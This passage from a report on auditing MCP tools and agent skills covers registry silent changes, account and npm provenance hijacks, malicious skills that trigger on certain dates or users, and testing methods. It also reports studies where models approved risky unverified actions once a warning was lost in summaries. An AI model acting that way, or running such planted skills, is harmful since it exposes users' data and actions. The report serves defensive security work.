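| Change between versions | Share of the 8,900 servers |
|---|---|
| Rewritten description | 36.4% |
| Package added | 11.1% |
| Hosted address added | 10.4% |
| Package removed | 9.4% |
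| Hosted address removed | 6.6% |
| Hosted address moved to a different hostname | 4.2% |

The figure for silent changes is less alarming than it sounds because Kraishan counted every rewritten description as a silent change. About 90% of the servers with a silent change had a rewritten description, and many of the rewrites may only have corrected a typo or made the text clearer.

The moved addresses matter more for security. For 370 servers, the name in the registry stayed the same but the address changed to a different hostname (the part of a web address that identifies the machine). An agent's requests, and any passwords or documents in them, could then go to a different operator. Kraishan doesn't claim that any of these moves were malicious and expects most were routine, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The 370 servers are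 4.2% of all 8,900, but many of the 8,900 have no hosted address, so the rate among hosted servers must be higher.

Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was less than a day. Kraishan concludes that a typical review at installation describes a server that has already changed. This conclusion seems too strong, because developers often correct a listing just after publishing it, and someone who installs the server months later would get the corrected version.

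Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious security finding (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 3.4). Kraishan suggests that careless development may cause both the silent changes and the serious findings. Size could also explain part of the link, since larger servers had more findings and may change more often. In a sample checked by hand, only 56% of the scanner's findings were correct. Neither recent maintenance nor a declared licence predicted serious findings after Kraishan accounted for stars, code size, age and whether the project was archived.

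The census also leaves out the changes that matter most to an agent. The registry doesn't store the names, schemas and descriptions of a server's individual tools, so Kraishan couldn't compare them. The comparison didn't cover changes inside a package either. It would presumably have counted an update like `postmark-mcp` 1.0.16 as no change, because only the code and the version number were different.

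### Abandoned and renamed accounts

A listing can also lead to different code if the account behind it changes hands. Li and Gao collected 67,057 entries from six registries in mid-2025. They checked ownership in four of the registries, which had 52,539 entries. These four only list servers, and the files are hosted elsewhere, almost always on GitHub.

Of the 1,379 dead links found, 212 pointed to GitHub accounts that no longer existed and whose names anyone could register. GitHub releases the name of a deleted account after 90 days. An attacker could register one of these names, create a repository with the old name and fill it with harmful code. The registry's old listing would then work again and point to the attacker's server.

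Renamed accounts carry a similar risk. When a developer renames an account, GitHub redirects links from the old name to the new one. The redirect stops if someone else registers the old name and recreates the repository. Li and Gao found 304 entries exposed to this risk. Together, the two groups make up about 1% of the entries in the four registries. The study shows only that these takeovers were possible, since Li and Gao didn't attempt any or look for past ones.

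Li and Gao also found a more direct route on one registry, mcp.so, where developers can post sample configurations. Nine of 5,659 samples contained the developer's own GitHub access token, and five of the tokens still worked. Anyone who copied a working token could have gained permission to change the developer's code. When Li and Gao repeated the search later, they found only one token, which had expired.

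The same weakness affected npm until recently. npm's trusted publishing system accepts new versions of a package from the automated build of a chosen GitHub repository, so the developer doesn't need to store a password there. According to *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026), the security company Bloom found that npm identified the repository by its name instead of its permanent ID number. Anyone who claimed an abandoned name could therefore publish to the package without stealing a password.

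Bloom identified more than 1,500 vulnerable packages, with over 10 million combined downloads, and reported blocking a customer's AI agent that tried to install one. GitHub, which owns npm, released a fix on 2 October 2026. According to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026), links between a package and a repository now expire after 48 hours if nobody has validated them.

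### What pinning, hashes, signatures and provenance prove

Suppose an auditor has examined version 1.4.2 of `convert_currency`, the invented tool with the faulty division. A user who wants to run exactly that version can take four precautions.

A user can pin a tool's version by specifying 1.4.2 instead of "latest" in the configuration. New releases then have no effect until someone changes the number. But pinning the tool doesn't necessarily pin its dependencies. If `convert_currency` accepts any version of a library, a fresh installation may include library code that the auditor never saw. Kraishan found unpinned or unverified dependencies in about 3% of 14,353 scanned servers.

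Users can check whether a tool has changed since its audit by comparing hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. The auditor publishes the hash of the audited file, and the user's computer calculates the hash of the downloaded one. If the hashes match, the files are the same for all practical purposes, since changing even one character would produce a different hash. A lock file can also store the version and hash of every dependency.

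The developer signs the file's hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with access to the private key signed the file, but that person may have stolen the key.

The service that builds a package signs a provenance statement that names the source repository, the build service and the script that ran. A user can then reject any package that came from a different repository, even if it has the right name.

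`convert_currency` could pass all four checks and still return 80 USD for 100 EUR. The checks identify the file and where it came from, but none of them tests the exchange rate. If the developers correct the division in version 1.4.3, a user pinned to 1.4.2 will keep getting the wrong amount.

Pinning `postmark-mcp` to version 1.0.15 would have kept the added line out. A signature would not have helped, because the package's own developer made the change. Provenance would have helped a user who required the package to come from Postmark's repository, because an impostor couldn't have produced a valid statement naming that repository.

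### Malicious packages with valid provenance

Provenance offers less protection if attackers get inside the genuine build process. This happened on 11 May 2026 to TanStack, a family of widely used JavaScript libraries. SLSA (2026), a project that defines security levels for software builds, describes the attack in three steps:

1. The attackers proposed a change to TanStack's code. An automation script ran the proposed code with the project's own permissions.
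2. That code planted altered files in a cache, a store of downloaded files that TanStack's release script later reused.
3. When the release script ran, the planted code copied a temporary login token from the computer's memory and used it to publish packages on npm.

The attackers published 84 malicious package files across 42 TanStack packages, and the attack spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. The provenance statements on the TanStack packages named the correct repository, script and build service, because the genuine build process had produced the packages.

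npm's provenance reaches only SLSA's Build Level 2, although some reports said the packages met Level 3. Level 2 confirms which service built a package, while Level 3 also requires the service to keep builds from interfering with one another. The SLSA project argues that a true Level 3 service would have blocked this attack. The project has an interest in defending its standard, but it acknowledges that Level 3 can't show whether the source code is harmless.

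One hygiene signal, Scorecard's Dangerous-Workflow check, might have helped here. It looks for automation scripts that run outsiders' code with a project's permissions, which was the first weakness the attackers used. Both build runs that published malicious packages also failed, so an alert for packages published during failed runs could have exposed the attack within minutes.

Similar cases followed during 2026:

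- In June, attackers put backdoors in 32 packages under Red Hat's official name on npm, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Attackers Hijack Red Hat npm Scope to Steal Cloud Secrets*. Tech Times' *Red Hat npm Packages Compromised, 57 More Follow* (2026) adds that the hijacked build system gave them valid provenance.
- In August, attackers published ten malicious versions of a code generator, all with valid provenance, according to Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026).
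- In September, Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, described another compromised package with valid provenance.

Many MCP servers are published through npm too, so a "verified provenance" label on one of them deserves the same caution.

An independent rebuild can catch some of these attacks. Another party builds the package from the same source on separate machines and compares the result with the original package. If the build normally produces identical files, a difference should appear when the original build was tampered with. A rebuild would miss the wrong division in `convert_currency` because the error is in the source, so the files would match.

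### Rescanning after every change

A registry can repeat its audit whenever a new version appears, for instance by rerunning the sandbox test that Glama uses on open-source servers. Comparing each version with the last also makes a reviewer's job easier. In `postmark-mcp` 1.0.16, for example, the change was one line long. Koi says its software flagged that package because the package's behaviour had changed.

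There are so many updates that even a low false-alarm rate would create a lot of work. Kraishan's census compared 37,160 pairs of consecutive versions from less than a year. If a scanner wrongly flagged 2% of harmless updates, roughly the rate at which Snyk Agent Scan flagged benign skills in MalSkillBench, a registry would have had to handle about 740 false alarms.

Users may also install an update before anyone has scanned it. Waiting a few days gives scanners time to work, but it isn't always enough. The public warning in OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) appeared on 26 September, nine days after the malicious version of `postmark-mcp`, so a one-week delay would have been too short. Longer delays leave users exposed to flaws that developers have already fixed. A sensible compromise is to hold back ordinary updates and review urgent security fixes separately.

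Rescanning is much weaker for hosted servers, because the operator can change the code without releasing a new version. An auditor can store a hash of the server's tool list and check it at each connection. This reveals a changed description or input schema, but not a change in the code behind it. If `postmark-mcp` had been a hosted service, the added BCC would have left the tool list unchanged, and test emails would have arrived with no sign of the extra recipient. Repeated test calls with known answers can catch a tool whose results have changed, but not one that secretly copies its users' data.

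Kraishan recommends that registries keep a history of each server's tool definitions and ask users to agree again when a hosted server's address changes. Until registries do this, a user's software can record the original hostname and alert the user if it changes. If an operator offers both a hosted server and a package, the user can get more assurance by installing the audited package at a fixed version.

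### Changes made by the agent's own software

A tool's results pass through an agent framework, a library that connects tools to the model. An MCP result can include plain text, a separate structured object (such as an amount and a currency in named fields), an error flag, and other content such as images or links. The framework determines how much of this reaches the model and in what form.

Patodiya (2026), in *Localizing Post-Wire Semantic Changes in MCP Agent Frameworks*, sent 18 specially designed results through four Python frameworks, made by Google, LangChain, Microsoft and OpenAI. For 13 of the 14 results in the main test, at least one framework preserved all the required information while another did not.

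Google's framework passed every main case. Microsoft's turned structured objects into ordinary text. OpenAI's framework kept structured values and the error flag available to the application, but generally didn't send them to the model as separate items. This could make an agent less cautious, because the agents in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* noticed far more faults when a tool reported an error. The text of a failed result may still reveal the problem.

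In one extra case, changing the form of the data also changed its meaning. The structured object contained the decision "deny", while the accompanying text contained "allow". A program that read the text OpenAI's framework prepared for the model got "allow" with the default settings and "deny" with another documented setting. A setting in LangChain's framework passed on both, so the program could at least detect the conflict.

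Patodiya chose these cases and didn't run any models, so they show only what can happen. The strict pass mark also exaggerates some differences. OpenAI's framework failed 21 checks on rich content, but 18 of those would pass if an empty optional field counted the same as a missing one.

The host application can run a different tool from the one the model chose. When Li and Gao connected two servers that both offered a tool called `send_email`, the code editor Cursor always ran the one listed first, even if the model had picked the other. Cursor acknowledged the behaviour and classed it as a functional issue. An audit of either server's package would have missed the fault. An auditor could find it only by testing the tool in the same application, with the other servers connected.

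## What would an audit of a tool's behaviour have to include?

No audit can settle every question about a tool's behaviour. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given behavioural property. The only exceptions are properties that every program has or that no program has. Converting currency correctly isn't an exception, because only some programs do it.

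If a perfect checker for currency converters existed, it could also be used to determine whether any other program ever finishes running. Someone could write a converter that first runs that program, ignores its result, and then converts the amount correctly. The checker would pass this converter only if the other program finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program, so the perfect checker can't exist.

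Rice's theorem rules out a universal checker that a registry could run on every listing and always trust. It is still possible to prove that a particular program is correct, and an auditor can gather evidence about specific claims, such as whether a converter uses the right rate.

### Turning a description into claims

`convert_currency`, the invented tool that divides by the exchange rate instead of multiplying, is described as converting an amount at the current rate. Before testing this, an auditor has to decide how old a "current" rate can be, which currencies the description covers and how much rounding to allow. A testable version might be: "For 30 listed currencies, the result is within 0.5% of the amount converted at the rate published in the past hour."

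Other claims may be only implied. Users would expect the tool to report an error if they enter a currency code that doesn't exist, and to contact only its rate provider. The developer is best placed to write these claims down. If the auditor has to write them, the auditor should note this in the report, because the developer may never have promised these things. Before anyone runs the tool, a program such as DCIChecker can then look for claims that the code plainly contradicts.

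The main practical obstacle is the test oracle problem, which is the difficulty of knowing what the correct output should be.

### Checking the answers

The simplest method is to call the tool with inputs whose correct answers the auditor already knows. At 1 EUR = 1.25 USD, 100 EUR should become 125 USD, but `convert_currency` returns 80, so it fails on the first call. This method works especially well for facts that don't change, such as the number of feet in a metre. For an exchange rate, the auditor has to record the correct rate at the time of each call.

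An auditor can easily test thousands of inputs by comparing the tool with an independent one, because nobody has to work out each answer. A disagreement shows that at least one tool is wrong, but not which one. Agreement is weak evidence that the answers are right if both tools get their rates from the same service or one is a copy of the other.

An auditor with no reference can use metamorphic relations, which are rules about how the outputs of two or more calls should be related. *Metamorphic Coverage* (Ba, Jiang and Rigger, 2026) gives the example of a function that should return the absolute difference between two numbers but mistakenly adds 1 unless the first number is larger. Swapping the numbers should leave the result unchanged, but the function returns 2 for (2, 3) and 1 for (3, 2), which exposes the fault. Adding 4 to both numbers should also leave the result unchanged, but this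 relation misses the fault because the function returns 2 for both (2, 3) and (6, 7).

Swapping works because the two calls run different code, and only one of them runs the faulty part. Ba and colleagues studied five testing methods for database engines, compilers and constraint solvers. The fixes for 50 of the 64 bugs these methods had found included changes to code that only one call in a pair had run. An auditor who has the code can therefore favour relations whose paired calls take different paths through it. This isn't possible with a hosted server whose code is private.

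Two relations seem natural for `convert_currency`:

- Doubling the amount should double the output. The tool converts 100 EUR to 80 USD and 200 EUR to 160 USD, so it passes.
- Converting an amount and then converting it back should return the original amount. The tool converts 100 EUR to 80 USD. On the way back, the rate is 0.80 euros per dollar, and 80 / 0.80 = 100 EUR, so it passes again.

More relations of this kind wouldn't help. The tool returns exactly what a correct converter would return if every exchange rate were reversed, and the reversed rates are as consistent with one another as the real ones. To expose the fault, the auditor needs information from outside the tool, such as an independent rate. Here, just knowing that a euro is worth more than a dollar would be enough.

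The same relations can catch other faults. If the tool multiplied correctly but added a hidden fee of 1 USD, it would convert 100 EUR to 126 USD and 200 EUR to 251 USD. Doubling 126 gives 252, not 251, so the tool would fail the test even if the auditor didn't know the exchange rate. The auditor should make the two calls close together, or a real change in the rate could look like a fault.

### Watching for side effects

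A tool can return the right answer and still copy the user's data to a stranger. An auditor can check for this by running the tool in a sandbox, recording its effects, and comparing them with the claims about what it does.

Guo and colleagues tested each malicious skill they generated for MalSkillBench by having a real coding agent load it in a sandbox. The intended behaviour appeared for 94.5% of the attacks written as code but only 75.8% of those written as instructions. Instructions have an effect only if the agent follows them. An auditor should therefore run a skill several times, preferably with more than one agent, before reporting that it has no hidden effects.

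A malicious tool may also appear harmless during a test. OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026), a list of security risks from a non-profit software security foundation, describes skills that turn harmful only for a certain user, on a certain date, or when a certain file is present. It recommends running skills in a sandbox and comparing what they do with what they declare.

The sample sandbox code in the same document would make a poor audit because it turns off the network and returns only the script's printed output and exit code. Turning off the network limits the damage a harmful script can do, but the tester wouldn't learn where the script had tried to send data. A simulated network that accepts and records the attempt would be more informative.

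### Repeating the checks

A tool's behaviour can change after the audit, even if its user has pinned the version. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording a trusted tool's responses to a set of test inputs, then later sending it a secret random selection of those inputs and comparing the responses. The comparison ignores details expected to vary, such as timestamps.

In eleven rechecks of 16 published MCP servers over eleven weeks, 7 of the 59 tools changed their responses although the version numbers stayed the same. Three of the seven changed after a reinstallation, which may have brought in newer dependencies.

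In a separate test with altered tools, the method worked well if the recorded inputs could reveal the change. An exact comparison accepted an altered tool in 0.6% of trials with 32 random inputs and in none with 64. But two other tools always passed because none of the recorded inputs could reveal their changes. Subtle changes also take more inputs to find. In the mathematical guarantee that Chen and colleagues derive, halving the average difference between the old and new responses quadruples the number needed.

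These comparisons show whether a tool has changed, not whether its output is correct. If the auditor had recorded 80 USD as the response for 100 EUR, the faulty `convert_currency` would pass and a corrected version would raise an alarm. Normal changes in the exchange rate would raise alarms too. For this tool, the auditor should instead repeat the comparison with an independent rate.

An agent's success rate is a poor substitute for these checks. When Chen and colleagues gave an agent tools that had changed, the changes affected 15 of 16 tasks. Checking the tools' responses first reduced this to 9, but the agent's measured success rate stayed the same.

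### What 300 successful tests show

Suppose the developers of `convert_currency` correct the division and an auditor wants to know how often the new version fails. If a tool fails on a share *p* of requests, the chance that it passes *n* random tests is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

The chance that a tool with a 1% failure rate passes 300 independent tests is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. If a tool passes all 300, the auditor can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1%. With no failures, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests. A single failure in 300 tests would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

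The limit applies only to inputs like those tested. For example, if the new version goes wrong on amounts above 10,000 EUR, no number of tests on smaller amounts will find the fault.

A random sample of real requests could miss it too. If one request in 1,000 is for more than 10,000 EUR, there is a 74% chance (0.999³⁰⁰) that a sample of 300 includes no such request. The auditor would still be right that the failure rate is below 1%, but the failures would affect the largest payments.

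To reduce this risk, the auditor can test each range of amounts separately and add values near likely limits, such as 0, 9,999, 10,001 and the largest amount the input schema accepts. These hand-picked cases can expose a fault but don't count towards the 300 random tests. The auditor also needs new random inputs after each repair, because the developers could otherwise pass the same test by fixing only the cases that failed.

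### Tools with no single right answer

Comparing outputs with known answers is of limited use for testing a tool that searches the web or writes summaries. Two good summaries of the same report, for example, may have hardly a sentence in common. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, presents checking the relations between outputs for related inputs as a way to test tasks like these.

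*From Untestable to Testable* (2026) describes a review of 1,024 papers that produced 191 relations for 24 language tasks. One relation is that paraphrasing the input should not change the output. The researchers programmed 36 of the relations and ran about 560,000 tests on three older language models, with mixed results. When a model breaks a relation, the cause may lie in its training, so there may be no faulty line of code to fix.

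For a search tool, an auditor could restrict a query to one website and check that every result comes from that site. The auditor could also open the links and check that the quoted text appears on each page. A tool that always returned an empty list would pass both tests, so the auditor should also search for pages known to exist.

For a summarising tool, the auditor could change an important figure in the source document and see whether the summary changes to match. Relevance and serious omissions are harder to check with fixed rules, so people would have to judge a sample of outputs. At least two reviewers should work independently, and the report should include their rate of agreement. If they often disagree, the claim they are checking is probably too vague to test.

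### Testing servers that are already running

Tests on live servers can reveal problems that the source code doesn't show, such as an operator's decision not to require a login. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) searched the public internet for MCP servers in July 2026 using eleven sources, including package registries, MCP directories and internet-wide scans. Padilla confirmed 640 servers and tested 414 of them with Corvus, a program with 13 modules that inspect a server's published information and 21 that send it requests.

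After checking the findings by hand, Padilla reported 68 vulnerabilities. One server passed search text straight to its database, so a specially written query returned far more data than a normal one. Another server would fetch any web address an outsider gave it. When Padilla gave it an internal address where Amazon's cloud stores login credentials, the response took 11.9 seconds instead of 0.3. Padilla took this as proof that the server could reach the credentials, but a connection timeout might cause the same delay.

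The study's headline figures are also easy to misread. Of the tested servers, 91.8% didn't use OAuth, a standard system for granting access, but some of these had other protection, such as a secret key. Only one scan counted servers whose tools needed no login at all, and it found 106 out of 464 (23%). Padilla also counted 687 tools that let a caller run commands on the server's machine, but this count was based on the tools' names and descriptions, so it doesn't show how many of them work.

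Padilla argues that static analysis of source code would have missed the flaws described in detail. That claim seems too strong for the database flaw, since static scanners routinely look for unchecked input in database queries. The advantage of live testing is clearer for login settings, network access and servers whose code is private. Measuring that advantage would require running static and live tests on the same servers and comparing the findings.

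Live test results can also go out of date quickly. Three days after one scan, 41.6% of the servers it had confirmed were no longer reachable.

An auditor should also get the operator's permission and use a test account. For hosted servers, for example, Glama uses test credentials supplied by the servers' maintainers. Padilla tested only servers that were open to the public, limited the number of connections, left out attacks meant to overload a server, and reported the flaws to the maintainers before naming the servers. But the paper doesn't mention asking the operators for permission, and making a server public doesn't mean agreeing to have it attacked. Permission and a test account matter even more for tools that send emails or move money, because a test call could do real harm.

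All of these were security tests, and none checked whether a tool's answers were right.

### What the report should state

The report should identify the exact version and file hash, the test dates, who wrote the claims and who paid for the work. For each claim, it should give the method, the inputs and any failures. The table shows an example for version 1.4.2 of `convert_currency`, which still has the faulty division.

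| Claim | Method | Inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result is within 0.5% of the published rate | Comparison with an independent rate at the time of each call | 300 random amounts from 1 to 10,000 EUR, converted to USD | 300 failures; every result matched division by the rate |
| The output is proportional to the amount | Doubling the amount | 50 pairs of amounts in the same range | No failures |
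| An unknown currency code produces an error | Known answers | 20 invalid codes | 2 failures; the tool returned 0 with no error |
| The tool contacts only its rate provider | Network record in a sandbox | All the calls above | No other address contacted |

The report should also list what the auditor didn't test. Here, that would include other currencies, amounts above 10,000 EUR and any hosted copy of the tool. Without this list, a reader could assume the audit covered everything.

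The failed inputs and outputs should be available too, so that the developer can reproduce the fault and other people can check the auditor's work.

### How a warning gets lost

Even a careful report may reach an agent only as a summary written by another agent. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) studied what happens when a warning disappears before it reaches the agent. The experiments concerned permission to act, not tool audits, but an audit's warnings could get lost in the same way.

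Hu asked eleven language models to approve or refuse actions, such as giving a contractor access to company data. A note said that the action was authorised but marked this claim as unverified. When Hu removed the marking, one model's approval rate for risky actions rose from 5% to 60%, and another's from 9% to 98%. Several other models had approved most of the risky actions even with the marking.

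Ordinary summarising often removed the warning that a note was unverified. Five models dropped it in 36% to 90% of cases when they shortened notes for storage in an agent's memory. Hu then passed the notes through a summariser and a memory step before a third model decided whether to approve risky actions. Approval rose from at most 5% to between 57% and 81%, depending on the model.

A better summariser helped little. It kept the warning's wording in 98% of cases, but the two models tested with it still approved 43% to 48% of the risky actions. The summary often put the authorisation first and the warning at the end, where its connection to the claim was less clear. When the warning survived, one model refused every safe request as well.

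Hu recommends storing the verification status in a separate data field attached to the claim, which software can pass on unchanged. The study didn't test a complete system like this, and most of its models were small or old, but the design would suit audit reports. A summary could easily shorten "correct in 300 tests up to 10,000 EUR; larger amounts not tested" to "audited and correct". With separate fields for the result and the tested range, the agent's software could block a conversion of 50,000 EUR even if a model left out the warning. This may also work better than a reliability label in the text, since such labels only slightly changed how often agents adopted false search results.

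### Separate findings or a single score?

Averaging the results in the table could give `convert_currency` a respectable score even though every amount it returned was wrong, because the tool passed every test of two claims and 18 of 20 tests of a third. A single score is still convenient for someone comparing hundreds of tools, and a registry needs some way to rank its search results.

Verdicts in words lose information too. OpenClaw mentions one skill that ClawHub's automated reviewer rated "suspicious" and that had 173 findings from SkillSpector. The verdict alone doesn't show how many findings a skill has or what they concern.

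An average also depends on what it includes. NVIDIA measures how much a skill helps an agent by running the same tasks with and without it. In August 2026, the average improvement across more than 300 of its own skills was 31 points out of 100. Leaving out security raised this to 39, because agents already scored 97 on security without the skills and had little room to improve. Someone who needs right answers would find the correctness score more useful, which rose from 46 to 87.

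A registry could keep the separate findings and set a minimum for the claims that matter most. `convert_currency` would then fail because its amounts are wrong, however well it did on the rest. Among tools that met the minimum, a score could still help users decide which reports to read first.

### Who pays, and who chooses the tests?

Behavioural tests cost more than checking for a licence file, and the work grows with every update. OpenClaw says that ClawHub handles thousands of published skills and updates a day, using millions of GPT-5.5 tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for). Testing one claim with 300 calls after each of the 37,160 version changes in Kraishan's census would have taken about 11 million calls, some to services that charge per request.

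A registry could save money by starting with a few known-answer calls per tool. It could keep the 300-call tests for tools that handle money, health or other matters where mistakes are serious, and repeat a smaller set between updates.

Developers could pay for audits of their own tools, since they benefit from a good result. But they could choose a lenient auditor or withhold a bad report. A registry could discourage this by listing every audit when it begins and publishing the outcome, whatever it is.

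If the registry pays, it can test competing tools in the same way, although it may be reluctant to reject many of its own listings. The organisations that use the tools have the strongest interest in accurate results, but they would duplicate much of each other's work if each tested separately. Registries could reasonably run basic tests on every tool, while users pay for deeper tests of the tools and inputs that matter to them.

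The choice of tests can matter as much as who pays. NVIDIA evaluated its own skills, so the large gains may partly reflect a choice of tasks that suited them. NVIDIA notes that vaguely defined tasks measure a skill less precisely. For 85% of the skills, the agent attempted each task only once, and NVIDIA didn't report confidence intervals. The average gain ranged from about 2 to 46 points between products, so the overall average is a poor estimate of any one skill's gain.

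A better arrangement would combine the developer's knowledge with an outsider's independence. The developer could publish the claims and some example tests, and the auditor could add tests the developer hasn't seen. If all the tests were public, a developer could write code that returned the right answers only for those inputs. The auditor could reveal the tests the tool failed so the developer can repair it, then replace those tests before the next audit.

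### What registries and standards bodies ask for now

Most current requirements concern identity, security and documentation. The official MCP Registry, for example, checks who controls a server's name. MCP also has official conformance tests, which run clients and servers through set scenarios and check how they use the protocol (*MCPGuard*, 2026), but a server that follows the protocol fully can still return a wrong amount.

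Glama requires people who submit an open-source server to prove that they can change its code. It keeps the server out of search results until Glama can build it, and rescans it after every code change. For hosted servers, it regularly compares the tool descriptions and schemas with earlier copies. Glama reports more than a million scans in twelve months, which shows that a registry can run servers on a large scale. Glama could also add tests with known answers, at least for tools whose outputs are easy to check.

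Skill cards are a newer form of documentation. The template in NVIDIA's *Write Skill Cards People Can Trust* covers a skill's purpose, owner, licence, intended users, region of use, risks, output, version and ethical considerations. It also has a place for links to scan reports and other evidence, but no dedicated fields for the claims tested, the inputs covered or the failures. A complete card may therefore contain no evidence that the skill works.

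ClawHub now publishes a skill card with every skill. It shows who published the skill, where it came from, what it can do and what the automated reviewer found. OpenClaw says ClawHub verifies this information itself instead of relying on the publisher. That makes the card more trustworthy, but while it describes the skill's abilities and risks, it doesn't measure how often the skill's answers are right.

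NVIDIA has gone further with its own skills. In May 2026, it called skills "verified" if they were "cataloged, scanned, signed, and documented with a skill card". Its current definition adds an evaluation of the agent's work, including its correctness, with and without the skill, and NVIDIA publishes a report for each skill. Some official organisations on ClawHub are trying the same evaluation, and the results appear on a separate tab of the skill's page.

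OWASP's lists are guidance for developers and security teams, not conditions for publishing a tool. None of the ten risks in its skills list covers unintentional wrong answers. OWASP's *MCP Top 10*, which was still a beta version in November 2026, mentions misleading tool outputs only when an attacker causes them. These omissions make sense in a list of security risks, but a tool could avoid every listed risk and still be useless.

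OWASP's proposed *Universal Skill Format v1.0*, a common format for describing skills on different platforms, would require a name, version, description, permissions, risk level and file hash. Its example also includes a scan status, with the scanner's name, the date and the result "pass". A similar entry for each behavioural claim, with the inputs tested and the number of failures, would give an agent's software details that a one-word result leaves out.
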